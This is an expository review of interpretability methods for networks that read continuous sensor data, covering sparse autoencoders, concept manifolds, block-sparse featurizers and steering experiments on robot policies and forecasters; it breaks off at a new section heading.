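# Interpretable features in networks that read continuous sensor data

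## What a vocabulary does for interpretability, and what sensor data lack

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines one branch, mechanistic interpretability, as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand. Researchers in this branch began with image classifiers, where they found units that respond to curves, and then turned largely to language models. They developed the current tools on these models, whose inputs and outputs are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary.

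Many networks lack a vocabulary at their input, their output, or both. For example, a robot policy turns camera images and joint angles into motor commands, and a forecasting model uses three weeks of electricity demand to predict tomorrow's. Researchers now apply interpretability tools from language models to both kinds of network, and it is easy to overlook how much those tools relied on words.

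### Activations, features and directions

A network produces a vector of numbers, called an activation, at every layer for each position in its input (a word, an image patch, a time step). In the forecasting model Chronos-T5-Large, each activation has 1,024 entries. Most of the models discussed here are transformers, in which each layer adds its result to a running sum called the residual stream. Interpretability studies usually take their activations from that sum.

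A feature is a recurring internal variable of the network that stands for some property of the input, the state or the planned output, such as "the gripper is closed" or "demand has just jumped". Published definitions differ. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, require a structure among the activations that predicts a concept and also causally affects the behaviour associated with it. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, count any concept or relation that researchers try to measure or manipulate inside a network, so a quantity that the network carries but never uses would still qualify. Barez and colleagues also allow a concept to lack any natural human description, but reserve the word "feature" for representations of concepts that people can interpret. This distinction seldom matters for text, but it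 might for a walking robot, because people may have no words for the variables it needs for balance.

The obvious candidate for a feature is a single neuron, one entry of the vector. But single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which is known as polysemanticity, and so researchers look for directions in the activation space instead. The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks represent features as such directions. In its strong version this goes for every feature, and an activation h is approximately a weighted sum:

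h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

Each φ is a feature's fixed direction, and each α is that feature's strength on the current input. The dot product of φ with h measures the strength, and adding a multiple of φ to h changes it. In the textbook example, which uses word vectors, the step from "king" to "queen" is roughly the step from "man" to "woman". The weak version of the claim is that some features, though not necessarily all, behave this way. Lee and colleagues object that the weak version is nearly impossible to refute, and that a claim of linearity has a definite meaning only for a stated model, layer, feature definition and dataset. For example, GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, reportedly scored 75% on one analogy test and under 30% on a larger one.

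Superposition occurs when a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. Three dimensions have room for only three mutually perpendicular directions, so a fourth feature must overlap with the others. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated the effect in very small networks, and *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) sets out the arithmetic. A matrix W compresses M feature strengths f into N < M numbers, x = Wf, and the network estimates the original strengths as f′ = ReLU(Wᵀx + b), where ReLU turns negative values into zero. The off-diagonal entries of WᵀW give the interference, which is how strongly one feature affects the estimate of another. This interference is tolerable as long as few features are active at once.

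That large trained networks use superposition is still a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons can arise without any shortage of dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, adds that activations alone can't settle the question without a list of features, an error tolerance and a type of decoder. Nobody has such a list of features for sensor data.

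### A sparse autoencoder in three dimensions

If features overlap, some procedure must pull them apart. The usual one is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rebuilds each activation from a few entries of a large learned dictionary. Each entry is called a latent, and a latent is a candidate feature. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, use a form that takes three lines to write down:

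z = TopK(W_enc(h − b))

ĥ = W_dec z + b

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖²

The encoder W_enc gives every latent a score. TopK keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero. The decoder W_dec holds one direction per latent, and the reconstruction ĥ is the sum of the active directions, each multiplied by its score, plus a constant vector b. Training adjusts the matrices and b until the squared error is small across many activations.

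This made-up example has three dimensions, four latents, k = 2 and b = 0. The decoder directions are d₁ = (1, 0, 0), d₂ = (0, 1, 0), d₃ = (0, 0, 1) and d₄ = (0.6, 0, 0.8), and the encoder uses the same four vectors. The activation is h = (0.8, 2, 0.65).

- Encode: the dot products of h with the four directions are 0.8, 2, 0.65 and 1.
- Keep the two largest: z = (0, 2, 0, 1).
- Decode: ĥ = 2d₂ + 1d₄ = (0.6, 2, 0.8).
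- Compare: the error is e = h − ĥ = (0.2, 0, −0.15), and its squared length is 0.0625, about 1.2% of the squared length of h.

TopK removed latent 1, which had a fairly high score of 0.8. Interference from latent 4 contributed 0.6 of that score because the two latents' directions overlap.

Real dictionaries are larger. Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million latents on GPT-4, and *Dissecting Chronos* (Mishra, 2026) used 8,192 latents per layer with k = 64 on the forecaster. Robot studies often use a variant from *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), which picks the largest scores across a batch of activations, so a complicated activation can use more than k latents and a simple one fewer. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) applies block-sparse featurizers to robots. These featurizers replace single directions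 with small subspaces.

Low reconstruction error does not make an SAE's latents meaningful. As an extreme case, Gao and colleagues describe an infinitely wide SAE with k = 1, which could reconstruct every possible activation perfectly by keeping a separate latent for each one, but would reveal no structure. Evidence that a latent represents something has to come from outside the SAE.

### Measuring and changing a feature

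A probe is a simple model, usually linear, that researchers train to predict a known quantity, such as how far a gripper is open, from the activations at one layer. If the probe succeeds, the information is present at that layer, but the network may not use it.

Attribution scores how much each part of the input contributed to one output, often by computing how much the output would change if a given pixel changed slightly. Barez and colleagues warn that different attribution methods can give substantially different scores for the same prediction, and that some are insensitive to the model's parameters.

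Ablation removes a feature from the activations and measures any change in the output. Because it intervenes on the network, it can support a causal claim, which a probe alone cannot do.

Steering changes a feature's strength instead of removing it, for example by doubling a latent's score. It relies heavily on the linear representation hypothesis. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that in practice a feature's direction can change from layer to layer, and that the directions of different features are rarely exactly perpendicular, so steering one feature also changes others.

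With an SAE, ablation and steering both happen in the code z, where the experimenter changes some entries and gets an edited code z′. The network, however, needs an activation and not a code. Writing Dec for the decoder, there are two ways to supply one. Replacement throws the old activation away and inserts the decoded code, h′ = Dec(z′). The alternative adds only the change:

h′ = h + Dec(z′) − Dec(z)

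Since h is Dec(z) plus the error e, this equals Dec(z′) + e. The two methods therefore differ by e, the part of the activation that the SAE did not reconstruct.

Suppose the experimenter ablates latent 4 in the example. Replacement produces (0, 2, 0), and adding the change produces (0.2, 2, −0.15). Suppose also that the next layer responds to the direction (4, 0, −3), which is perpendicular to d₄, so latent 4 has no influence on the response. The reading along this direction is 1.25 for the original activation, 0 after replacement, and still 1.25 after adding the change. An experimenter who used replacement would see the signal vanish and would credit latent 4 with an effect caused entirely by the SAE's error. Inserting the reconstruction ĥ with no edit also brings the reading to 0.

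In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) inserted unedited SAE reconstructions into OpenVLA, a policy that maps images and an instruction to robot actions. Its success rate fell from 68% to about zero at three of the four layers they tried, although the SAEs explained at least 91% of the variance. They therefore edit features by adding only the resulting change to the original activation. Mishra instead replaces the activation in Chronos with the decoded ablated code, so the fair comparison there is with an unedited reconstruction, not with the untouched model. Adding only the change can understate a feature's importance, because if the SAE captured only part of the feature, the rest stays in the reconstruction error e and survives the ablation.

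### Three jobs of a vocabulary

None of these operations tells anyone what latent 4 is about. In a language model the vocabulary supplies that, in three ways.

A vocabulary provides readable examples. A researcher can collect the passages on which a latent is most active and read them. If they are all about the Golden Gate Bridge, as with one much-cited latent in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, the researcher can form a hypothesis about the latent within a minute.

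It also names internal directions through the output layer. The last step of a language model multiplies the final activation by a matrix with one column per vocabulary entry, and thereby gives every entry a score, or logit. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the same step to an activation from the middle of the network:

p = softmax(W_out · norm(h))

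Here norm is the model's own final rescaling, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The projection requires no training and also works on the decoder direction of a latent. According to *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025), the top-ranked words often make sense to a reader. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) cautions that a readable activation does not prove that later layers use what it contains.

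Finally, the vocabulary makes it possible to automate the explanation of latents. One language model reads the passages that activate a latent and writes an explanation. A language model then predicts from the explanation alone where the latent will be active, and the explanation is scored by how well the predictions match the actual activations. There is hardly another way to explain millions of latents. The scores have a known bias toward overly broad explanations. Gao and colleagues describe a latent that activates at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", yet the explanation "stop" still scores highly, because the score depends mostly on covering the active cases and hardly drops for false positives.

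How much of this survives depends on the sensor.

| | Image patch | Joint angle | Electricity-load curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable examples | Mostly works | Fails for the number alone | Half works: the shape is visible, its meaning often is not |
| Names through the output layer | Fails, unless the network produces text | Fails | Returns numbers at best |
| Automatic explanation | Possible with a model that describes images | Only by way of video or other records | Has little text to build on |

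Among continuous sensor data, images suffer least from the lack of a vocabulary. People can look at the twenty patches that activate a latent most, and a captioning model can describe them. The interpretation is less precise than with words, because a patch doesn't have clear boundaries of meaning. If all twenty patches show car wheels, the latent could stand for wheels, circles, black rubber or the lower edge of a car. A pure image encoder also has no column for "wheel" in its output layer, although Jin and colleagues think the advantages of language largely carry over to vision models that generate text.

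A joint angle is much harder to interpret. An elbow at 0.73 radians looks the same whether the arm is reaching for a cup or withdrawing from it, so a reader can learn almost nothing from a list of the most activating values. The logit lens can't return words because the network outputs movements. Researchers have to find the meaning elsewhere, by watching video of the robot alongside the latent's activity or, as Jin and colleagues do, by grouping key moments of the movement into recurring events and scoring latents against those. Checking an explanation is also hard because it takes a closed-loop test, in which the robot's actions change what it senses next, and even then a change in motion may be noise.

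Anyone can see the morning rise and the weekend dip in a plot of a load curve. But a latent that is active during the morning rise might track its slope, its height, the hour, or a repeat of what happened 24 steps earlier, and the plot does not distinguish between these. Mishra used synthetic signals instead of words, correlating latents with signals whose trends, seasons and jumps were known in advance, but this left 82.8% of the latents unlabelled.

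### How sensor values enter real models

The use of tokens does not neatly separate language models from sensor models. *π0.5* (2025), which describes a robot policy of that name, states that it uses "token" loosely, for both discretized and continuous inputs.

Image patches are the most common example of tokens in the loose sense. The model cuts a picture into separate squares and turns each square into one vector. *M2Tok* (2026), for example, describes a robot model with a 16 × 16 grid, which gives 256 image tokens per frame. The content of each token is still continuous, and there is no list of possible patches. By contrast, the same model sorts each joint reading into one of 256 bins.

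Chronos goes further and treats a time series like a sentence. According to *Chronos* (2024), the model divides each series by s, the mean absolute value of its recent history, and sorts the results into equal bins between −15 and +15. Its vocabulary has 4,096 entries, including two markers for padding and the end of the series. *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance* (2025) gives the resulting step as 30s/(B − 1) for B bins. The step is about 3.7 megawatts for a district with an average load of 500 megawatts, and about 37 for a region with an average of 5,000. The bin for a scaled value of 1 thus means 500 megawatts in one series and 5,000 in the other. The training loss also doesn't account for how close neighbouring bins are, so the model has to learn this from the data.

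The output layer of Chronos has one column per vocabulary entry, so the logit lens would run, but it would return bins. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) reports that when Chronos forecasts a signal that alternates between 0 and 1, nearly all the probability falls on the two bins for those values. This shows which number the model predicts, but not why. Starting Chronos from the weights of a trained language model also gave no improvement over random weights, which suggests that its bins are not much like words. Other forecasters are even less word-like. *Benchmarking Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting Models on Neural Activity* (2025) notes that Moirai does not bin its values, and that the later Chronos-Bolt predicts quantiles directly.

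Robots add proprioception, the body's sensing of its own state. Policies that combine images, an instruction and robot state are called vision-language-action models. *How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found no consensus on how to feed the state into these models. π0.5 sorts each state value into one of 256 bins and writes the bin numbers into the prompt as ordinary text, which took roughly 66 tokens in the paper's setup. *MolmoAct2* (2026) describes a policy with 256 dedicated state tokens instead. If a joint's usual range is 180 degrees, each token covers about 0.7 degrees. Every joint uses the same tokens, so only their position in the sequence distinguishes an elbow from a wrist. For actions, the policy's tokenizer converts one second of motion into frequency coefficients, rounds them and merges common combinations into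 2,048 entries, so a single entry may not correspond to any posture or movement that a person would recognise. Both policies produce their final, continuous motion through a separate component called the action expert.

Other robot policies, such as OpenVLA-OFT and GR00T N1, keep the state continuous throughout and project it into the network as a vector of real numbers. In MolmoBot, according to *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), only the action expert receives proprioception, and the vision-language part does not. Learned walking controllers usually have a simpler design, in which a small network maps one vector of joint angles, joint velocities and body orientation to target joint positions, without a tokenizer for its inputs or outputs.

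Whether sensor data have tokens is therefore a matter of degree, because an encoding can have some properties of a word token and lack others. A word token has a position in a sequence, comes from a finite list and means something to a reader. An image patch has a position but doesn't come from a finite list. A Chronos bin has a position and comes from a finite list, but it doesn't stand for a fixed quantity. The state text of π0.5 is readable, but it gives bin numbers rather than descriptions such as "elbow bent". The joint vector of a walking controller has neither a sequence nor a finite list, but each of its entries has a name and a physical unit, which a Chronos bin lacks.

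## Is a feature a direction, a subspace or a curved set?

A joint reading has a name and a unit at the sensor. Inside the network it is only a contribution to an activation, and researchers disagree about the shape of that contribution. There are three main candidates:

- A direction, as in the linear representation hypothesis, is one fixed vector φ with one number α. One SAE latent can hold nothing else.
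- A subspace contains all mixtures of a few directions. The feature's value is then a short list of numbers.
- A curved set is a curve or surface inside a subspace. The value is still a list of numbers, but only some combinations ever occur.

A circle on a sheet of paper is a curved set. It spans both dimensions of the sheet, but one number, the angle, locates any point on it. Researchers call such sets concept manifolds. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) use the term for curved, low-dimensional structures on which activations appear to lie. They concede that the word "manifold" is "partly convention" and "partly hope", and they adopt its strict mathematical definition only as a working assumption.

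A direction suits properties that are either present or absent, such as "the gripper is closed". It can also suit some continuous quantities. The angle of an elbow that bends between 0 and 150 degrees might lie along one direction, with α growing as the elbow bends. But α then has to encode both whether the feature is present and its value, so a straight elbow and an absent feature produce the same activation. A wrist that turns all the way round is even harder to represent this way, because its postures at 1 degree and 359 degrees are almost the same, but those values are at opposite ends of a line.

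### A wrist angle in a dictionary of directions

Suppose a network stores the wrist angle a as two numbers, h = (cos a, sin a). As the wrist turns, h moves around a circle of radius 1, and similar postures always have similar activations.

Now suppose an SAE has m latents whose directions point outwards at equal intervals, and only one latent may be active at a time. Neighbouring directions are 2π/m apart, so h is never more than π/m from the nearest one. If the distance is δ, the best reconstruction along that direction has length cos δ and leaves an error of sin δ. The worst error is therefore

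sin(π/m)

which is 0.38 for m = 8 and 0.10 for m = 32. The average is better. Eight latents leave only about 5% of the squared length unexplained, so someone who looked at reconstruction alone would be content with this dictionary. Yet it has no latent for the wrist angle. It has eight latents that each cover a 45-degree wedge, and nothing marks them as parts of one quantity.

With two active latents, the four directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) are enough to reconstruct h exactly at every angle. At 120 degrees, h is (−0.5, 0.87), and the four scores are −0.5, 0.87, 0.5 and −0.87, of which TopK keeps 0.87 and 0.5. Still, no single latent represents the angle. The latent for (0, 1), for example, has the same strength at 60 degrees as at 120. Steering with that latent changes the length of h as well as its angle. Doubling it at 120 degrees gives (−0.5, 1.73), which points to 106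 degrees and is 1.8 times as long as any activation the network normally produces. To turn the wrist to 150 degrees, an experimenter would have to lower the (0, 1) latent from 0.87 to 0.5 and raise the (−1, 0) latent from 0.5 to 0.87 in the same edit.

A single two-dimensional block avoids these problems. Its code is the pair (cos a, sin a), where a is the wrist angle. The code has length 1 for every posture, so turning the wrist only rotates it.

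### How SAEs tile a curve

Bhalla and colleagues name these outcomes. An SAE captures a curved set if one small, fixed group of latents can reconstruct every point on it with little error. The dictionary of four directions comes close to this. An SAE tiles the set if different latents cover different stretches of it. One form of tiling is shattering, where the latents rarely overlap, as in the dictionary of eight wedges. Another is dilution, where many redundant latents overlap and no small group can reconstruct the whole set.

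Tiling comes from a training objective that doesn't fit the data, not from a failure to optimize it. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) traces it to the sparsity budget, which limits the number of active latents. Reconstructing the circle exactly takes two active latents per activation, while approximating it by the nearest direction takes one. If active latents are scarce and dictionary entries are plentiful, the best solution is to cover the circle with many entries and use one at a time.

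Bhalla and colleagues tested this account on synthetic activations. They mixed 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and helices, in 128 dimensions and trained SAEs with 512 latents. The SAEs captured the shapes best with about four active latents. With fewer, the SAEs shattered the shapes, and with many more, the SAEs diluted them.

They then examined Llama 3.1 8B, a language model, with five types of SAE. The model's activations for days of the week lie on a loop, and those for colours lie on a curved surface. None of the SAEs captured these shapes compactly. Reconstruction kept improving as the researchers added latents, and levelled off only when there were far more latents than dimensions in the shapes. When the inputs were calendar years, most SAEs had some latents for the last digit, active on every tenth year, and others for the decade. Llama's inputs were words about days and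 years, not measurements, so this is indirect evidence for sensor data. It does show that the SAEs used in language-model research split ordered quantities across separate latents.

It also helps explain some known weaknesses of SAEs. Two training runs can tile the same curve at different places, so their latents differ even though both runs reconstruct the activations well. Steering one latent pushes the activation off the curve, as in the wrist example. By contrast, when Bhalla and colleagues gradually moved Llama's activation from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, the output probabilities changed smoothly.

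In principle, an experimenter can reassemble the tiles afterwards. Comparing decoder directions doesn't help much, because (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular and nothing about them suggests that they belong together. Bhalla and colleagues instead look at which latents are active together. They write sᵢ = 1 if latent i is active and −1 if not, and fit an Ising model, which physicists developed for interacting magnets:

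p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

The hᵢ account for how often each latent is active overall, and the Jᵢⱼ measure direct links between pairs. Latents that jointly span a curve get positive links, while latents that tile a curve and exclude each other get strongly negative ones, so either sign can reveal a group. The method separated known groups for colours, days and temperature in Llama, while decoder similarity did not. But many latents take part in several shapes, which makes the links less clear, and the researchers call the procedure a workaround.

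### Every encoder favours some shapes

Choosing an SAE means choosing which shapes it can find. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, derived this from the encoder's formula. With ReLU or its variant JumpReLU, a latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from everything else. With TopK, latents compete, and each wins within a certain range of angles. Because k is fixed, TopK also spends equally many latents on every input. For a robot, this means that an activation with nothing but the state of the gripper in it gets as many latents as one that describes the posture of the whole arm. (BatchTopK relaxes this.)

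Hindupur and colleagues tested these limits on artificial clusters, scoring latents by F1, which reaches 1 only if a latent is active on every example of a concept and on nothing else. ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored 1 on a cluster that a flat boundary separated from the others, and at most 0.5 on a cluster without such a boundary. In another test, on clusters with between 6 and 126 dimensions, TopK reconstructed a cluster well only when k exceeded that cluster's dimension. The researchers' alternative, SpaDE, measures an activation's distance from learned prototypes. It scored 1 on both clusters in the first test and had the cleanest latents on DINOv2, a vision model trained on unlabelled images. However, SpaDE still splits a curve among several latents, because each prototype covers only one piece of it.

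DINOv2 lets researchers test the linear representation hypothesis on continuous inputs. The hypothesis predicts many more features than dimensions, nearly perpendicular directions, and few active features at a time. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE with 32,000 latents on the model's 768-dimensional activations, with about eight active per patch. It explained over 88% of the variance, but contrary to the hypothesis, its directions were more alike than random ones. Some came in opposite pairs, for example for white and black shirts. A single signed quantity would produce such a pair in an SAE whose codes can't be negative, because the SAE needs a separate latent for each sign.

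Three latents were active on every image and indicated whether a patch lay to the left, to the right or at the bottom. Patch position varies continuously in two dimensions, and Fel and colleagues followed it through the network. In early layers, the position signal occupied many dimensions, and a linear probe could identify each patch's exact place. By the last layers, the signal had shrunk to a smooth two-dimensional sheet. A subspace describes this feature much better than a list of separate directions does.

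The same paper proposes a bounded alternative to the curved set, called the Minkowski representation hypothesis. An attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors, which always lies in the region between them. Since the heads' outputs are added together, an activation would be a sum of points from several bounded regions, for example "rabbit" among animals plus "brown" among colours. If so, steering an activation in a straight line towards "rabbit" would first bring it closer and then overshoot. The proposal follows from how attention works, but the evidence so far is only suggestive.

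A dictionary that met all three conditions might still be impossible to interpret. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) argue in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that the conditions are at most necessary, because none of them guarantees that a person can interpret the directions. The same caution applies to blocks.

### Block-sparse featurizers

In a block-sparse featurizer (BSF), each of the G blocks has its own short code z_g, a list of r numbers, and its own decoder matrix D_g with r columns:

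z = Π_k(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = D₁z₁ + D₂z₂ + … + D_G z_G

Π_k enforces group sparsity. It computes the length ‖z_g‖ of every block's code, keeps the k longest codes whole, and sets the others to zero. Suppose two blocks have the codes (0.6, 0.6) and (0.8, 0.1), and k = 1. Π_k keeps both numbers of the first code because it is longer (0.85 against 0.81), even though the second contains the largest single number. If Π_k selected numbers one by one, a block could be half active, and its numbers would act as separate, ordinary latents. With r = 1, the formula is that of a TopK SAE whose codes may be negative.

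The numbers in a block need to be able to be negative. If a ReLU allowed only positive numbers, the block for the wrist could represent only a quarter of the circle.

Fel and colleagues, in *Structuring Sparsity*, derive the rule from a model of how activations arise. Each activation is a sum of points from a few curved sets, plus noise. If every set is usually absent and, when present, equally likely to contribute any point within a ball, then the most probable code minimises

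½‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · (number of active blocks)

The penalty λ for activating a block increases with the volume of the ball, but it doesn't depend on the values the block takes once active. The sparsity penalty therefore affects which features are present without constraining their values.

The length of a block's code, ‖z_g‖, measures how strongly the feature is present, like the strength of an SAE latent. The position of z_g within the block shows which value the feature has, and an SAE latent has no equivalent of this. The individual numbers in z_g have no meaning by themselves, because rotating the code and the decoder together changes neither the reconstruction nor the length. Researchers therefore usually plot a block along the directions in which its contributions vary most.

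On synthetic mixtures of known shapes, the best-matching block recovered 93% to 97% of the variance of each shape, while the best-matching SAE latent recovered about 53%. This gap overstates the advantage of blocks, because the test scored single units and one direction can reconstruct at most half the variance of an evenly covered circle. The researchers also generated the data from the same model that BSFs assume.

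The clearest evidence from a real network comes from InceptionV1, an early image classifier. Earlier work had found neurons in it that respond to curved lines at particular orientations, and then SAE latents that filled the gaps between those orientations. Fel and colleagues trained a BSF with 16-dimensional blocks and found one block that stays active at every orientation. As a synthetic line turned through 360 degrees, the block's contribution traced a closed curve. A plain circle, as in the wrist example, accounted for only 59% of the curve's variance. Another 18% came from a component that went round twice per turn, and 12% from one that went round three times, as if the network also stored cos 2a, sin 2a, cos 3a and sin 3a. Random noise of the same size would have put about 0.04% into each of these extra components. So the network represents orientation, a single number, as a curve through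 at least six dimensions, and a two-dimensional block would have missed much of it.

To study a physical quantity, they used DINOv3, DINOv2's successor, and computer-generated scenes in which they moved the sun, so they knew the sun's position and the brightness of each scene. One block tracked how much light reached the object, and another how much shadow it cast, whatever the object was. Part of this agreement comes from selection, because the researchers had picked the two blocks for following the lighting across the same set of scenes. Brightness showed up in the length of the block's code, which is a single number, so that result alone doesn't require a subspace. The evidence for a subspace is that position within the block put the lit regions in order of brightness.

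Fel and colleagues expect that block sparsity would fit video or language badly if applied directly, and they do not present blocks as a universal unit. Block sparsity does not account for how activations develop over time. The poor fit with video is a concern for robots, whose cameras produce it.

### Latents and blocks in two robot policies

*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* is the most direct comparison of SAEs and BSFs on a robot's own data. The researchers worked mainly with MolmoAct2 and π0.5. They kept a separate activation for every image, text and state token, whereas some earlier robot studies averaged all the activations of a time step into one vector, which mixes camera, text and joint information. They trained both kinds of dictionary on the same set of about 52 million activations from 45,344 recorded episodes.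 The BSFs used three-dimensional blocks.

To compare them as tools for control, the researchers placed two objects at opposite ends of a table and told MolmoAct2 to pick up one of them. They then looked for the smallest set of features whose editing redirected the predicted reach to the other. The search added features until the effect was at least 75% of that of activation patching, which replaces the full activations with those from a run aimed at the other object. Then it dropped every feature it could spare. On situations outside the search, they measured recovery as

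R = 100 · ⟨Δ_steer, Δ_patch⟩ / ‖Δ_patch‖²

where each Δ is the shift in the endpoint of the predicted movement. A value of 100 means that the edit moved the arm as far as patching did in the same direction.

They did this at three sites in the network. At layer 3, the noun in the instruction determines which object the policy targets. At layer 7, the image patches determine where the policy locates each object. At layer 23, a token that feeds the action output determines where the arm goes. The figures are averages over 52 comparisons.

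| Site | Blocks needed | Latents needed | Recovery with blocks | Recovery with latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noun, layer 3 | 2.15 | 3.50 | 83.8% | 81.9% |
| Image patches, layer 7 | 20.40 | 36.25 | 84.6% | 97.3% |
| Action readout, layer 23 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 99.7% | 98.2% |

At the noun, blocks did slightly better with fewer features, and at the action readout one feature of either kind was enough. At the image patches, the SAE transferred clearly better, although it needed more features. This is awkward for the view that blocks suit vision best, since the argument for blocks began with vision. A BSF variant with Fisher weighting, which penalises errors by their effect on the action, reached 88.3% at the patches with about 16 blocks.

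These tests only looked at predicted movements. In a closed-loop test, the researchers told the robot to put one object in a basket and edited the noun features throughout the episode so that it would choose another. They steered three pairs of objects in both directions, with 10 trials per direction, for a total of 60 trials per dictionary. With block edits, the robot went for the object the edit pointed to in every trial and finished the task in 56 (93.3%). With SAE edits, it went for that object in 53 trials (88.3%) and finished in 45 (75.0%). Four of the 11 extra successes came from a single case, in which the instruction named a towel and the edit pointed to a computer mouse. Block edits led to more completed trials in all six cases, but mostly by one or two out of ten.

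The dictionaries also contained features for the robot's own state. One block at layer 13 of MolmoAct2 is active on proprioceptive tokens, and its codes form three looping branches that merge into a common tail. Position along the branches tracks the reading, from 0 to 255. MolmoAct2's state tokens don't place similar values next to each other, so the network seems to have learned the order. The codes also vary with the joint the reading belongs to, which the shared tokens leave out. This is the study's closest match to the wrist example, but the evidence consists of coloured plots, and nobody has edited the block to see whether the arm responds.

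Other state features were simpler. The codes in a block for the gripper formed an X shape. They reflected how far the gripper was open and which of its sides a patch showed, and exactly one SAE latent covered each side. In π0.5, another block varied with the hand's position in space.

The study's most practical result is a feature for recovering from mistakes, a three-dimensional block at layer 9 of π0.5 that is active when the robot has missed an object and tries again. The researchers labelled 81 recoveries and 25 successful grasps in their own recordings, and the block was active in 56 of the recoveries and none of the successful grasps. They then searched DROID, a large dataset of robot demonstrations, for moments when the block was strongly active and found some in 4,866 of 74,604 episodes.

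To see whether the policy learned recovery from these moments, the researchers retrained it from the base model and removed the learning signal from actions that overlapped them. This masked 1.38% of the training tokens. A person then closed the gripper just before a grasp, and the researchers timed how long the robot took to reopen it. With masking, the average over 15 trials rose from 3.13 to 12.93 seconds. Masking a similar amount of randomly chosen data gave 4.34 seconds, and the best of the other selection methods gave 5.74. Without interference, the retrained robot completed all 20 trials at about the usual speed. The reopening times come from the paper's results table, which covers every method. The paper's running text instead reports five trials per method and a larger rise, from 1.89 to 14.25 seconds.

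Masking so little data caused a fourfold delay, which is strong evidence that the block identified the right demonstrations. It is weaker evidence that blocks work better than directions, because none of the comparison methods used an SAE latent. One method used a single direction, which the researchers fitted to their labelled moments, and it gave only 5.01 seconds. But that direction came from averaged activations, so the two methods differed in more than the number of dimensions.

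### Does a larger block win by capacity alone?

Better reconstruction by blocks isn't evidence that networks have multi-dimensional features, because a three-dimensional block contains three numbers and a latent only one. Fel and colleagues found on DINOv3 that reconstruction always improved as blocks grew, and they concluded that it can't be used to rank dictionaries. The comparison in *Interpreting Driving World Models with Spatial Block-Sparse Features* (Tao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has the same weakness, since it gives both kinds of dictionary 64 active units and thus gives blocks more numbers.

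One reply is to compare the two methods with the same number of active values rather than the same number of active units. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* used 21 active blocks of three dimensions in its main BSFs and 63 active latents in its SAEs, so both described an activation with 63 numbers. The SAE has more freedom in this comparison because it can combine any 63 latents, while the BSF must select its values in groups of three. The BSFs still did better on two measures across most of the network. Removing one block changed the predicted movement more than removing one latent, and the best single block predicted quantities such as hand position and task progress better than the best single latent.

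That reply is weaker than it looks because, although the total budget is equal, both measures still compare one block with one latent. Removing a block removes three numbers instead of one, and a probe on a block has three inputs instead of one.

Fel and colleagues address this by counting the bits needed to transmit an activation at a given accuracy. The count includes the list of active units, their values, the remaining error and a share of the dictionary itself. Grouping latents into blocks makes the list much shorter. Naming 8 active blocks out of 4,096 takes about 81 bits, while naming 24 active latents out of 12,288 takes about 247. A larger block has more values to transmit, so it saves bits overall only if its dimensions vary together. They choose the accuracy based on what the activations are used for. Classification hardly suffered when the activations lost 20% of their variance,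 but estimating depth, a continuous quantity, tolerated a loss of only about 10%.

On DINOv3, the BSF variant that forces the directions within a block to be perpendicular gave the shortest descriptions with blocks of two to four dimensions. For the plain variant, which the robot study uses, the best size was between one and three, so in some settings single directions did as well as larger blocks. Fel and colleagues add that the differences between neighbouring sizes are small and only the general tendency is reliable.

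They also found that blocks on DINOv3 spread over about three dimensions on average, even when they had 16 available. In MolmoAct2, blocks spread over about 5.3 of 16. Capacity alone would not explain why the blocks leave most of their dimensions unused, and this is probably the best argument that the features themselves have a few dimensions each.

The steering results don't settle the question, because a block counts as one feature even though editing it can change several numbers. The BSF edits changed more numbers than the SAE edits at all three sites: about 6.5 against 3.5 at the noun, 61 against 36 at the image patches, and 3 against 1 at the action readout. In the closed-loop test, the block edits changed 7 numbers on average and the SAE edits 2.5. The search stopped adding SAE latents once they passed the 75% mark, so nobody knows whether seven latents would have closed the gap between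 75.0% and 93.3%. Changing more numbers did not always help, since the blocks changed far more than the SAE at the image patches and still recovered less.

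## Choosing coordinates for a feature

A feature that occupies three dimensions can look simple in one set of coordinates and complicated in another. Researchers call such a set a basis, but they use the word for three separate choices. First, a system's designers choose how to record its input, such as in metres or millimetres, as joint angles or positions in space, or over time or by frequency. Second, researchers choose which directions of a hidden layer to examine, such as its individual neurons. Third, training an SAE or a BSF produces a dictionary, whose entries depend partly on chance.

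### Units and frames of the input

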